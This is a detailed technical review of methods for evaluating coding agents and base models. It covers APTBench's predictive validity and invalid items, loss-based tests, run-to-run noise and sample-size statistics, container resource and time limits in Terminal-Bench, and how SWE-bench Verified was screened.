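For the two types where the model writes a command, the answer must match the original exactly. In one published example, the plan includes installing the required libraries, and the record lists six commands already run. The expected answer is `pip install requests`. The plan doesn't mention `requests`, so a model that installed another necessary library first would get no credit. No model scored above 44% on this type.

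APTBench can test a checkpoint without post-training or containers, and the checkpoint generates almost no text. But judging by the typical lengths Qin and colleagues give for each question type, the software questions contain between 30 and 180 million tokens in total, similar to a full agent run in Epoch AI's set-up. Most of the saving therefore comes from skipping post-training.

### Results for 14 base models

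The table leaves out three of the eight question types, but the average includes all eight.

| Base model | Set-up plan | Set-up error | Locate the bug | Choose the patch | Choose the test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 84.0% | 85.7% | 33.6% | 66.0% | 28.0% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2% | 82.3% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.2% | 83.7% | 33.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% | 49.9% |
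| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.6% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 50.0% | 24.4% | 49.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 70.7% | 70.1% | 29.0% | 32.3% | 26.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 61.2% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 28.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 59.9% | 22.3% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 78.5% | 74.2% | 26.5% | 37.1% | 29.1% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% | 61.9% | 29.0% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.0% | 32.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
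| Gemma 3 27B | 52.4% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 27.9% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 29.3% | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 17.0% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.2% | 25.2% | 23.3% | 29.3% | 24.6% | 22.7% |

Even the best models score only a little above 25% on locating the bug and choosing the test. Random guessing would score 25% on locating the bug, and probably on choosing the test too, since the weakest models score close to that. These two question types hardly separate the models, although they make up more than a third of the questions. Most of the differences come from setting up projects. The three set-up types account for 61% of the 28-point gap between Kimi K2 and Qwen3-1.7B, choosing the patch for 18%, and locating the bug and choosing the test together for less than 5%.

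One question type can also distort the average. GLM-4.5 averaged lower than the smaller GLM-4.5-Air because it scored 0% on writing the next command for a bug fix, while GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. A model this strong is unlikely to get all 241 commands wrong by misjudging the bugs, so the format of its answers was probably at fault. Without that question type, GLM-4.5 would be ahead by about 2 points.

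Qin and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum size to be a good agent, because Qwen3-1.7B scored far below Qwen3-4B while the larger Qwen models scored about the same as each other. Results from two other developers' models, each with about 3 billion parameters, fit this conclusion. But Qwen3-4B also beat Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, so training data must matter a great deal too. The team suspects that developers who had agents in mind chose better data, but it did not train models on different data to test this.

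### How well the scores predict bug fixing

APTBench is useful only if a base model's score predicts how well the model will fix bugs after post-training. Qin and colleagues found that base models' scores on three general tests, MMLU (general knowledge), EvalPlus (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics), correlated only weakly with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six models with MMLU scores between 86% and 88% differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench scores correlated much more strongly with the post-trained models' results.

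Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten newer models. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a complete reversal.

| Test of the base model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| APTBench, web research questions | 0.962 | 0.903 |
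| APTBench, software questions | 0.942 | 0.879 |
| Set-up: choose the plan | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| Set-up: choose the cure for an error | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Set-up: write the next command | 0.851 | 0.842 |
| Bug fixing: choose the next step | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Bug fixing: choose the patch | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Bug fixing: locate the bug | 0.457 | 0.377 |
| Bug fixing: choose the test | 0.434 | 0.316 |
| Bug fixing: write the next command | 0.394 | 0.232 |
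| CRUXEval-O (predict a program's output) | 0.814 | 0.758 |
| RepoBench (complete code using other files) | 0.690 | 0.830 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.151 | 0.091 |
| HumanEval | −0.369 | −0.394 |

Ten models is a small sample. If the models were independent, APTBench's Pearson correlation of 0.94 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.77 to 0.99. The range for HumanEval would be −0.81 to 0.34, so APTBench's lead over it is probably real. Its lead over CRUXEval-O is less certain, because CRUXEval-O's range, 0.38 to 0.95, overlaps with APTBench's. The models are also not fully independent, since three are Nemotron models and two are DeepSeek models.

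Despite its high correlation with SWE-bench Verified, APTBench may mostly measure some general quality of a base model, such as its ability to use a long record of someone else's work, rather than bug fixing. The questions about web research predicted SWE-bench Verified scores slightly better than the questions about software did. One of the best predictors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.988, was a task in which the model answers a question in Chinese from a record of web searches. Among the software questions, those about setting up a project predicted the scores better than those about locating the bug. APTBench would still help a developer choose between models, but a low score would not show which skill needs more training data.

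Qin and colleagues found an even stronger correlation after they dropped the two types of bug-fixing question with the longest prompts. They think some models handle long prompts badly. But agents also work with long records, so this weakness should lower their later scores too. In the newer comparison, only one of the two types, which requires the model to write an exact command, predicted poorly. Dropping questions after seeing the results can also make a correlation look better than it would on new models.

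### Questions with wrong answers

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions automatically, running code where necessary. They judged 727 (43%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or not the only right one.

| Question type | Audited | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch | 232 | 27% |
| Choose the next step | 243 | 33% |
| Choose the test | 1,060 | 42% |
| Choose the cure for a set-up error | 147 | 90% |

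In one question, options A and C are both to run the script again, but only A counts as correct. Such duplicates can easily occur when the wrong options come from later steps of the same attempt, because agents often repeat a step. Another question is about how a project processed its data, but the official answer is to reinstall a library.

The audit comes from a team with a competing method, and its automated reviewer may have made mistakes. Still, the examples are clear. The question type that asks for the fix to a setup error has the highest share of invalid questions, and it also contributes most to the gap between Kimi K2 and Qwen3-1.7B. Scores on this type nevertheless have a Pearson correlation of 0.871 with SWE-bench Verified. Stronger models may be better at guessing which option the question writer intended, even if that option doesn't answer the question.

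Some models may also have seen the answers in training, since the patches in SWE-bench Lite and the attempts from SWE-smith are public. Qin and colleagues reduced this risk for the set-up questions by choosing projects from recent conferences, but later models may have seen those projects too.

### Measuring prediction loss

A simpler test measures how much probability a base model assigns to text known to be good. This is close to what pretraining already measures, and it needs no questions or containers for each checkpoint. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, used the loss on a codebase to choose the base model for its Composer 2.

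The usual unit is bits per byte. If a model gives probability p to a text of B bytes, its loss is

−log₂(p) / B

and lower is better. The command that fixes both username patterns is about 60 bytes long. At 0.100 bits per byte, a model would write exactly this command about once in 64 tries, and at 0.149 about once in 490.

The evidence on loss is mixed. *HE-SNR* (2026) measured loss on agents' reasoning and commands during the mid-training of two LongCat models and found that it did not track their later SWE-bench scores. The models' top prediction was already correct for more than 90% of tokens, so the loss mainly measured how closely they could reproduce one particular attempt, even though a model can fix a bug in other ways.

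Yu and colleagues tried to solve this by measuring the loss only on the decisive step, the first one after which all the tests pass. To find it, they replayed successful attempts by strong models and ran the tests after changes to the code. For the username bug, an agent that edited the two validators one at a time would reach this step with the second edit. On attempts from the DeepSWE benchmark, the loss on the decisive step had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with 0.915 for the loss on all steps.

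Even the loss on all steps did well here, so the choice of step cannot fully explain the disagreement with *HE-SNR*. It may be easier to distinguish ten different models, whose later scores ranged from 39% to 81%, than checkpoints of one model.

The team built two more tests on the same step. One asks the base model to choose between the real step and three alternatives that failed the tests. The other lets the model take over from that point, and counts a success if any of its K attempts passes. The team compared all three tests on the models that it had fine-tuned in the same way:

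| Base model | Resolved after fine-tuning | Loss, in bits per byte | Chose the right step | Passed within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

All three tests rank the models correctly, but the multiple-choice scores differ by less than 3 points, while the final scores differ by more than 30. The team's largest set has 756 multiple-choice questions, and chance alone moves a score on that many by nearly 2 points. The multiple-choice test could rank very different models but would probably not distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. Letting the model take over separates models much better, but again requires containers.

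None of the three tests covers the search for the bug, because the base model's prompt includes the steps a stronger model took before the decisive one. By then, the stronger model has read the issue, found the file and usually tried something.

### Running base models as agents after all

In 2025, Qin and colleagues wrote that end-to-end tests of base models were not feasible. A year later, much of the same team published a method that makes them possible, called ASAP. It treats an attempt as a document for the base model to continue:

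1. The record of the attempt uses headings for the reasoning and simple tags around commands and their output, a style common in pretraining data.
2. It starts with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. The team checked that these steps do not give away the fix.
3. If the model submits without editing anything or repeats itself, it gets one hint. If it does the same again, the attempt ends.

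With ASAP and SWE-agent's tools, six base models resolved between 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The scores depend heavily on the format. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B resolved 33% with the chosen format, 24% without the three opening steps, and 4% when it had to write everything in JSON. Most of the zeros in the earlier test may therefore have come from the format, although the two studies tested mostly different models.

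Qin and colleagues tested ASAP on checkpoints of a single run, a kind of evidence that APTBench lacked. Their model has 30 billion parameters and went through five stages of pretraining. The table shows how much its ASAP scores changed in the last third of each of the first four stages, next to the average of conventional tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

| Stage | What the training added | Change with ASAP | Change on conventional tests |
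|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | +2.23 points | +0.25 |
| 2 | Better text, with questions and instructions | +0.73 points | +2.31 |
| 3 | Records of agents at work, longer documents | +4.35 points | +0.09 |
| 4 | Still longer documents | +1.10 points | −0.13 |

Over all of stage 3, the score rose from 10.2% to 27.3%. In the stage 2 trajectories, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of attempts produced a patch that applied. That figure reached 64% in stage 3, as the model edited files and ran tests more often. The team changed both the data and the length of the documents at this point, so it can't tell which change helped.

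Part of such a rise may come from familiarity with how agents work, which post-training would teach the model anyway. The team found some evidence for this when it gave four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and tested them again with SWE-agent.

| Model | Base model with ASAP | After light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
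| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but the two weak models gained about 12 points and the two strong ones about 3. The gap between first and last shrank from 27 points to 19.

ASAP avoids post-training, but it still needs containers and many attempts. The team made eight attempts per task, or 4,000 per checkpoint, more than twice as many as in the cost example above.

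### Fine-tuning each checkpoint briefly

The most direct method is still to give every checkpoint the same short post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* did this with about 430,000 trajectories from several frameworks, and reports that the SWE-bench Verified scores for one of its models vary by about 1 point from run to run. That is precise enough to detect differences of a few points.

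However, a short post-training may not predict the result of a long one. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 19.6% after ASAP's light fine-tuning, while *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 63.5% for a version of the same model with much more elaborate training, measured with mini-SWE-agent. Gains that large could easily reverse the ranking of two base models a few points apart. The same problem affects every correlation in this field, because the final scores come from companies with different post-training methods. The fairest evidence comes from models with identical fine-tuning, which so far covers only three models in one study and four in another.

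*Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a model on the fixed steps of Agentless, such as locating a bug and repairing it, and found that these skills carried over when the model later worked as an agent. This supports APTBench's idea of testing the parts of bug fixing separately, though APTBench's bug-location question would need to distinguish better between models. *PACE* selects items from ordinary benchmarks to predict agent scores, without trying to isolate skills. Its average error was below 4 points across 14 models, at less than 1% of the cost of a full agent run.

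The developer with 20 checkpoints can measure loss on successful attempts for every checkpoint, because it takes little compute, and a sudden change would be a reason to look closer. Choosing between two data mixes requires stronger evidence, such as ASAP or a short fine-tuning of both models, repeated often enough to show that the difference is larger than the noise.

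## Repeated runs and machine resources: how much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured the noise in SWE-bench Verified scores by testing the same agents repeatedly. They used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-Preview, which is based on it, and Devstral 2, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter coding model. Each model ran in two frameworks, R2E-Gym's and nano-agent. DeepSWE-Preview had used R2E-Gym's framework in training. The team wrote nano-agent, a minimal framework, for itself, so none of the models could have trained on it.

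The team also tested each model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developer recommends. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each next token from the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

That makes 12 combinations. Ten runs of each on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories and used 25.58 billion tokens. The table gives the average score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation, which measures how much a single run typically differs from the average.

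| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-Preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran it once before a small change and once after could report a gain of 3 points even if the change did nothing. This variation is too small to explain the largest differences in the table, such as the 29 points that Devstral 2 lost in R2E-Gym.

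Results on individual tasks are less stable than the total, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an experiment at Shandong University that included 45 especially hard tasks. Rerunning an unchanged set-up typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, the same share as switching to another framework. So if one agent solves a few tasks that another fails, that is weak evidence that their skills differ.

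### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores stable in the KTH study, although in theory a model at that setting gives the same answer every time. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in none. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

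(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. A server running a language model handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it splits up and orders its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is most likely.

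Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed together, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who use a model over the internet cannot make this change, because it has to be made on the server.

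Small differences between runs affect agents more than chatbots, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones and each command changes what the agent reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-Preview in nano-agent, runs typically first differed at the 5th token with the recommended temperature and at the 56th with temperature 0.

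In one Django task, the agent had to make it possible to loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, and the second searched the whole folder. Both found the right file. The first run then broke the file by putting the new method in the wrong place, but the second resolved the task.

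Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower the score. At that setting, DeepSWE-Preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because the test then measures the model at a setting people may not use.

### One success in five attempts, or five out of five

Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of pass@1, but it hides whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting pass@k, for at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate of the second is

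pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is again the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs include at least three successes, so pass@5 is 100%. But pass^5 is only 56/252, or 22%.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

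In five attempts, DeepSWE-Preview can be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% sometimes, and 47.1% never. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the share solved at least once (pass@5) would be 88% and the share solved every time (pass^5) would be 0.5%. The expected figures of 52.9% and 15.5% are much closer together because many tasks are reliably easy or too hard for this agent.

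The pass@5 score is relevant to someone who can run an agent five times and recognise a correct patch, for example by running good tests. A company that lets an agent change code with little review needs it to succeed every time, so pass^5 is more relevant. DeepSWE-Preview's pass^5 is less than half its usual score.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for comparing two averages:

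n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of full benchmark runs for each system, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference in scores. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the systems are equally good. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes

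2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8

or 9 runs per system. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

The study's 120 runs used an average of 213 million tokens each. The last column below multiplies that average by the number of runs for both systems.

| True difference | Runs per system if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 1.8 | Total tokens if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 15.3 billion |
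| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 3.8 billion |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 billion |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 billion |

At the prices Vals AI paid in 2026, 18 full runs would cost about $900 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $11,600 with Claude Opus 5. A large AI company can afford that, but it is a lot for a university group, as the KTH team acknowledges.

Estimating the scores of the best current models takes fewer runs. The study's agents scored between 16% and 64%, where many tasks can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If tasks succeed or fail independently, an agent that averages 97% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points. But the differences between such agents are also smaller, so comparing them can still take many runs.

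### The uncertainty from having only 500 tasks

Even an infinite number of runs would leave some uncertainty, because the 500 tasks are a sample of all the bugs that the benchmark could have included. Another 500 might have been slightly easier or harder. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a score from one run into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks

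The variance between tasks comes from some tasks being easier than others. The variance within a task comes from the agent sometimes solving it and sometimes failing. When each result is either 0 or 1, the two together give a standard error, the typical size of the error in a score, of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is now the number of tasks. For Devstral 2 in nano-agent, with a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, this is 2.15 points. The variation between runs accounts for 1.1 points of it. Standard deviations combine as squares, so the choice of tasks contributes √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.85 points. Ten runs would reduce the total only from 2.15 to 1.88.

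Adding tasks would make scores more precise than adding runs would. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of 16 models on 99 programming problems, found that, for a fixed number of answers, attempting many problems once each gives the most precise score. But new problems also need reliable tests, which makes them more expensive than repeated attempts at old ones.

Repeated runs help much more when comparing two similar systems on the same tasks. A task that is hard for both lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this on two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the model's run-to-run variation did. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 times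 its standard error, which is weak evidence. Averaging the results of five neighbouring checkpoints for each version raised the ratio to 3.5, which is strong evidence.

Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two different models with one run each is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. By this rule, a lead on SWE-bench Verified must exceed about 4.2 points to be statistically significant when scores are around 63.5%, and about 1.5 points when they are around 97%. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.6 points, or three tasks, which is too little to show which model is better.

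*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found the same problem on the official leaderboard. The leading entries all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. The data were enough to divide the entries into three groups, or two after a stricter test, but not to rank them fully.

### Memory limits: Anthropic's experiment

Repeated runs on one computer system cannot reveal an error that affects all of them equally. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes such an error in tests with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do varied work on a command line. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

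The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced memory and processor limits. A container has two such settings:

- The guaranteed allocation is the amount that the system reserves for the container.
- The kill limit is the amount at which the system shuts the container down.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system used it as both the guaranteed amount and the upper limit. If a task's recommended amount was 4 GB, even a brief peak above 4 GB ended the attempt. The official leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

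Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from this strict one to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the framework and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
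| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. This hardly affected the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The agents were also solving tasks by methods that had been impossible with fewer resources, such as installing large libraries or running memory-intensive test suites.

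One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's standard data science libraries. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes little memory. The memory limit therefore affects both which models do better and what the task tests.

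Issue fixing is less sensitive to machine resources. Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. The score rose steadily with memory, but Anthropic gives no significance test. If the noise was similar to the median noise in the KTH study, the difference would have a standard error of about 1 point, so part of the gain could be chance.

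Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent crashes but close enough that scores are about the same at either end. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed allocation met this condition. Anthropic also suggests running tests at different times and on different days, because it has noticed scores changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators used the same documented set-up.

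### Time limits

A time limit can affect scores even more than memory. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex in the same framework. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) repeated the test and found a gap of 11.4 points. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, often while waiting for a long process such as a large installation, compared with 29% for the older one. The prompt did not mention the time limit.

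On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model led by 7 points, so the leaderboard's order clearly depended on speed as well as skill. The newer model still might not win with unlimited time, because those tasks may have suited it.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. They concluded that Terminus 2, the slower framework, had run out of time rather than made the model less capable.

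### What Terminal-Bench has changed

Terminal-Bench has since adopted much of this advice. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of the 28 had allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution, and nine depended on something on the internet that had changed. The fixes raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared.

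The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). In version 3.0, the team began telling agents how much time they had. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the team set resource limits using Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, adds that the new version uses fixed versions of its container images, which prevents the changes that rebuilding can cause.

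Terminal-Bench also gives its version numbers a fixed meaning, so that users know which old results they can still compare:

| What changes | Example | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First number | New tasks, different memory or time limits | Run the agents again |
| Second number | A test that was too strict | Grade the saved work again |
| Third number | Documentation | Keep the results |

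The two memory settings are still not fully separate. According to *Managing Resources*, part of Harbor's documentation, Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, lets each task state only one amount of memory. The person running the test can use it as a guaranteed allocation, a kill limit, both or neither, and by default the choice depends on the cloud provider. Two evaluators can enforce the same number differently, although this should matter less now that the amounts are larger.

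The small number of tasks is harder to fix. Wang points out that the Terminal-Bench team's measure of error covers variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. On the 74 tasks of version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, and five attempts per task can remove only part of that error.

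## SWE-bench Verified: what it contains and what the 2026 audit found

Extra runs reduce the effect of chance on a score, but they don't help when a task's tests reject correct patches. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench had this problem. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to filter out such tasks, and it became the version that AI companies usually reported for new models.

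### Why OpenAI screened the tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the project to the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could make its models dangerous. The ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" level in the framework's autonomy risk category, so a benchmark that underestimated models could hide a risk. At the time, the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench and 43% of SWE-bench Lite.

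OpenAI found that the benchmark itself caused some of the failures. Its environments were hard to set up reliably, which the new Docker harness addressed. Some tasks also had vague issue descriptions, or tests that required something not stated in the issue.

One example comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked why. The developers decided to phase the option out, so the task's test checks that using `copy` produces a warning with the wording they chose in the pull request, including two version numbers. An agent would fail this test if it made the option work or worded the warning differently.

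### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks, chosen at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. The developers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they got time to study them. Three developers reviewed each task separately, which came to about 55 reviews per person.

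Reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two main questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 made a task unsuitable. Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other serious problem. OpenAI used the harshest of the three reviewers' ratings, so one reviewer was enough to remove a task.

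| Result of the review | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Removed for any reason | 68.3% |

About 539 tasks passed. OpenAI selected 500 of them, including as many as it could that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

With Agentless, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. To check whether the score rose only because Verified's tasks were easier, OpenAI compared tasks with similar time estimates. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly for the shorter tasks, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible tasks from every group.

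But many of the removed tasks were probably possible. If x is GPT-4o's score on them, then approximately

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%

and x is about 8%. OpenAI expected its strict rule to remove some good tasks, and accepted this in exchange for more confidence in the ones that remained.

The screening also removed long tasks more often than short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take more than an hour. Only 45 such tasks are in Verified. If no others passed the screening, the pass rate was 12% for long tasks and 37% for shorter ones. A long fix involves more decisions, so the issue is probably more likely to leave out one that a test depends on.

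### What the 500 tasks contain

Most of the remaining fixes are small. The table combines OpenAI's counts with the average patch sizes from Brand and Denain's analysis for Epoch AI.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed by the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
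| Over 4 hours | 3 | Under 1% | Not given |

The estimates assume an engineer who knows the codebase and can work out the solution, and they may be too low. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and METR's engineers may not have known the projects well. The ranking of the tasks seems more reliable than the times, since tasks with longer estimates also have fixes that change more lines.

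Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, meaning changes to the structure of existing code. The average fix changes 1.87 functions.

The tasks come from the same 12 Python projects as the full benchmark, but they are spread even less evenly. Django's share rises from 37% to nearly half. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together supply more than 80% of the tasks, and the five projects with the fewest tasks supply about 8%.

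Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest are from about 2013. One concerns moving a Django project from Python 2 to Python 3, a change that most Python programmers finished years ago. Brand and Denain point out that the tasks make little use of newer Python features such as type hints, which label the kind of data each variable holds. Old code is still a normal part of software work, and companies often keep it running long after official support ends.

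### Which skills it tests

A typical task tests whether an agent can use a clear report to find and change a function or two in a large codebase. Brand and Denain considered this much closer to real programming than self-contained puzzles are, partly because the bugs come from real users.

The benchmark leaves out most work that starts with a decision about what to build. Brand and Denain list system design, new features and restructuring code among the engineering work it hardly covers. Engineers also get vague requests and have to ask questions or rely on experience. The 2024 reviewers removed tasks with vague issues because a fixed set of tests cannot grade a reasonable answer to an unclear question, but this also made the benchmark less like engineers' ordinary work.

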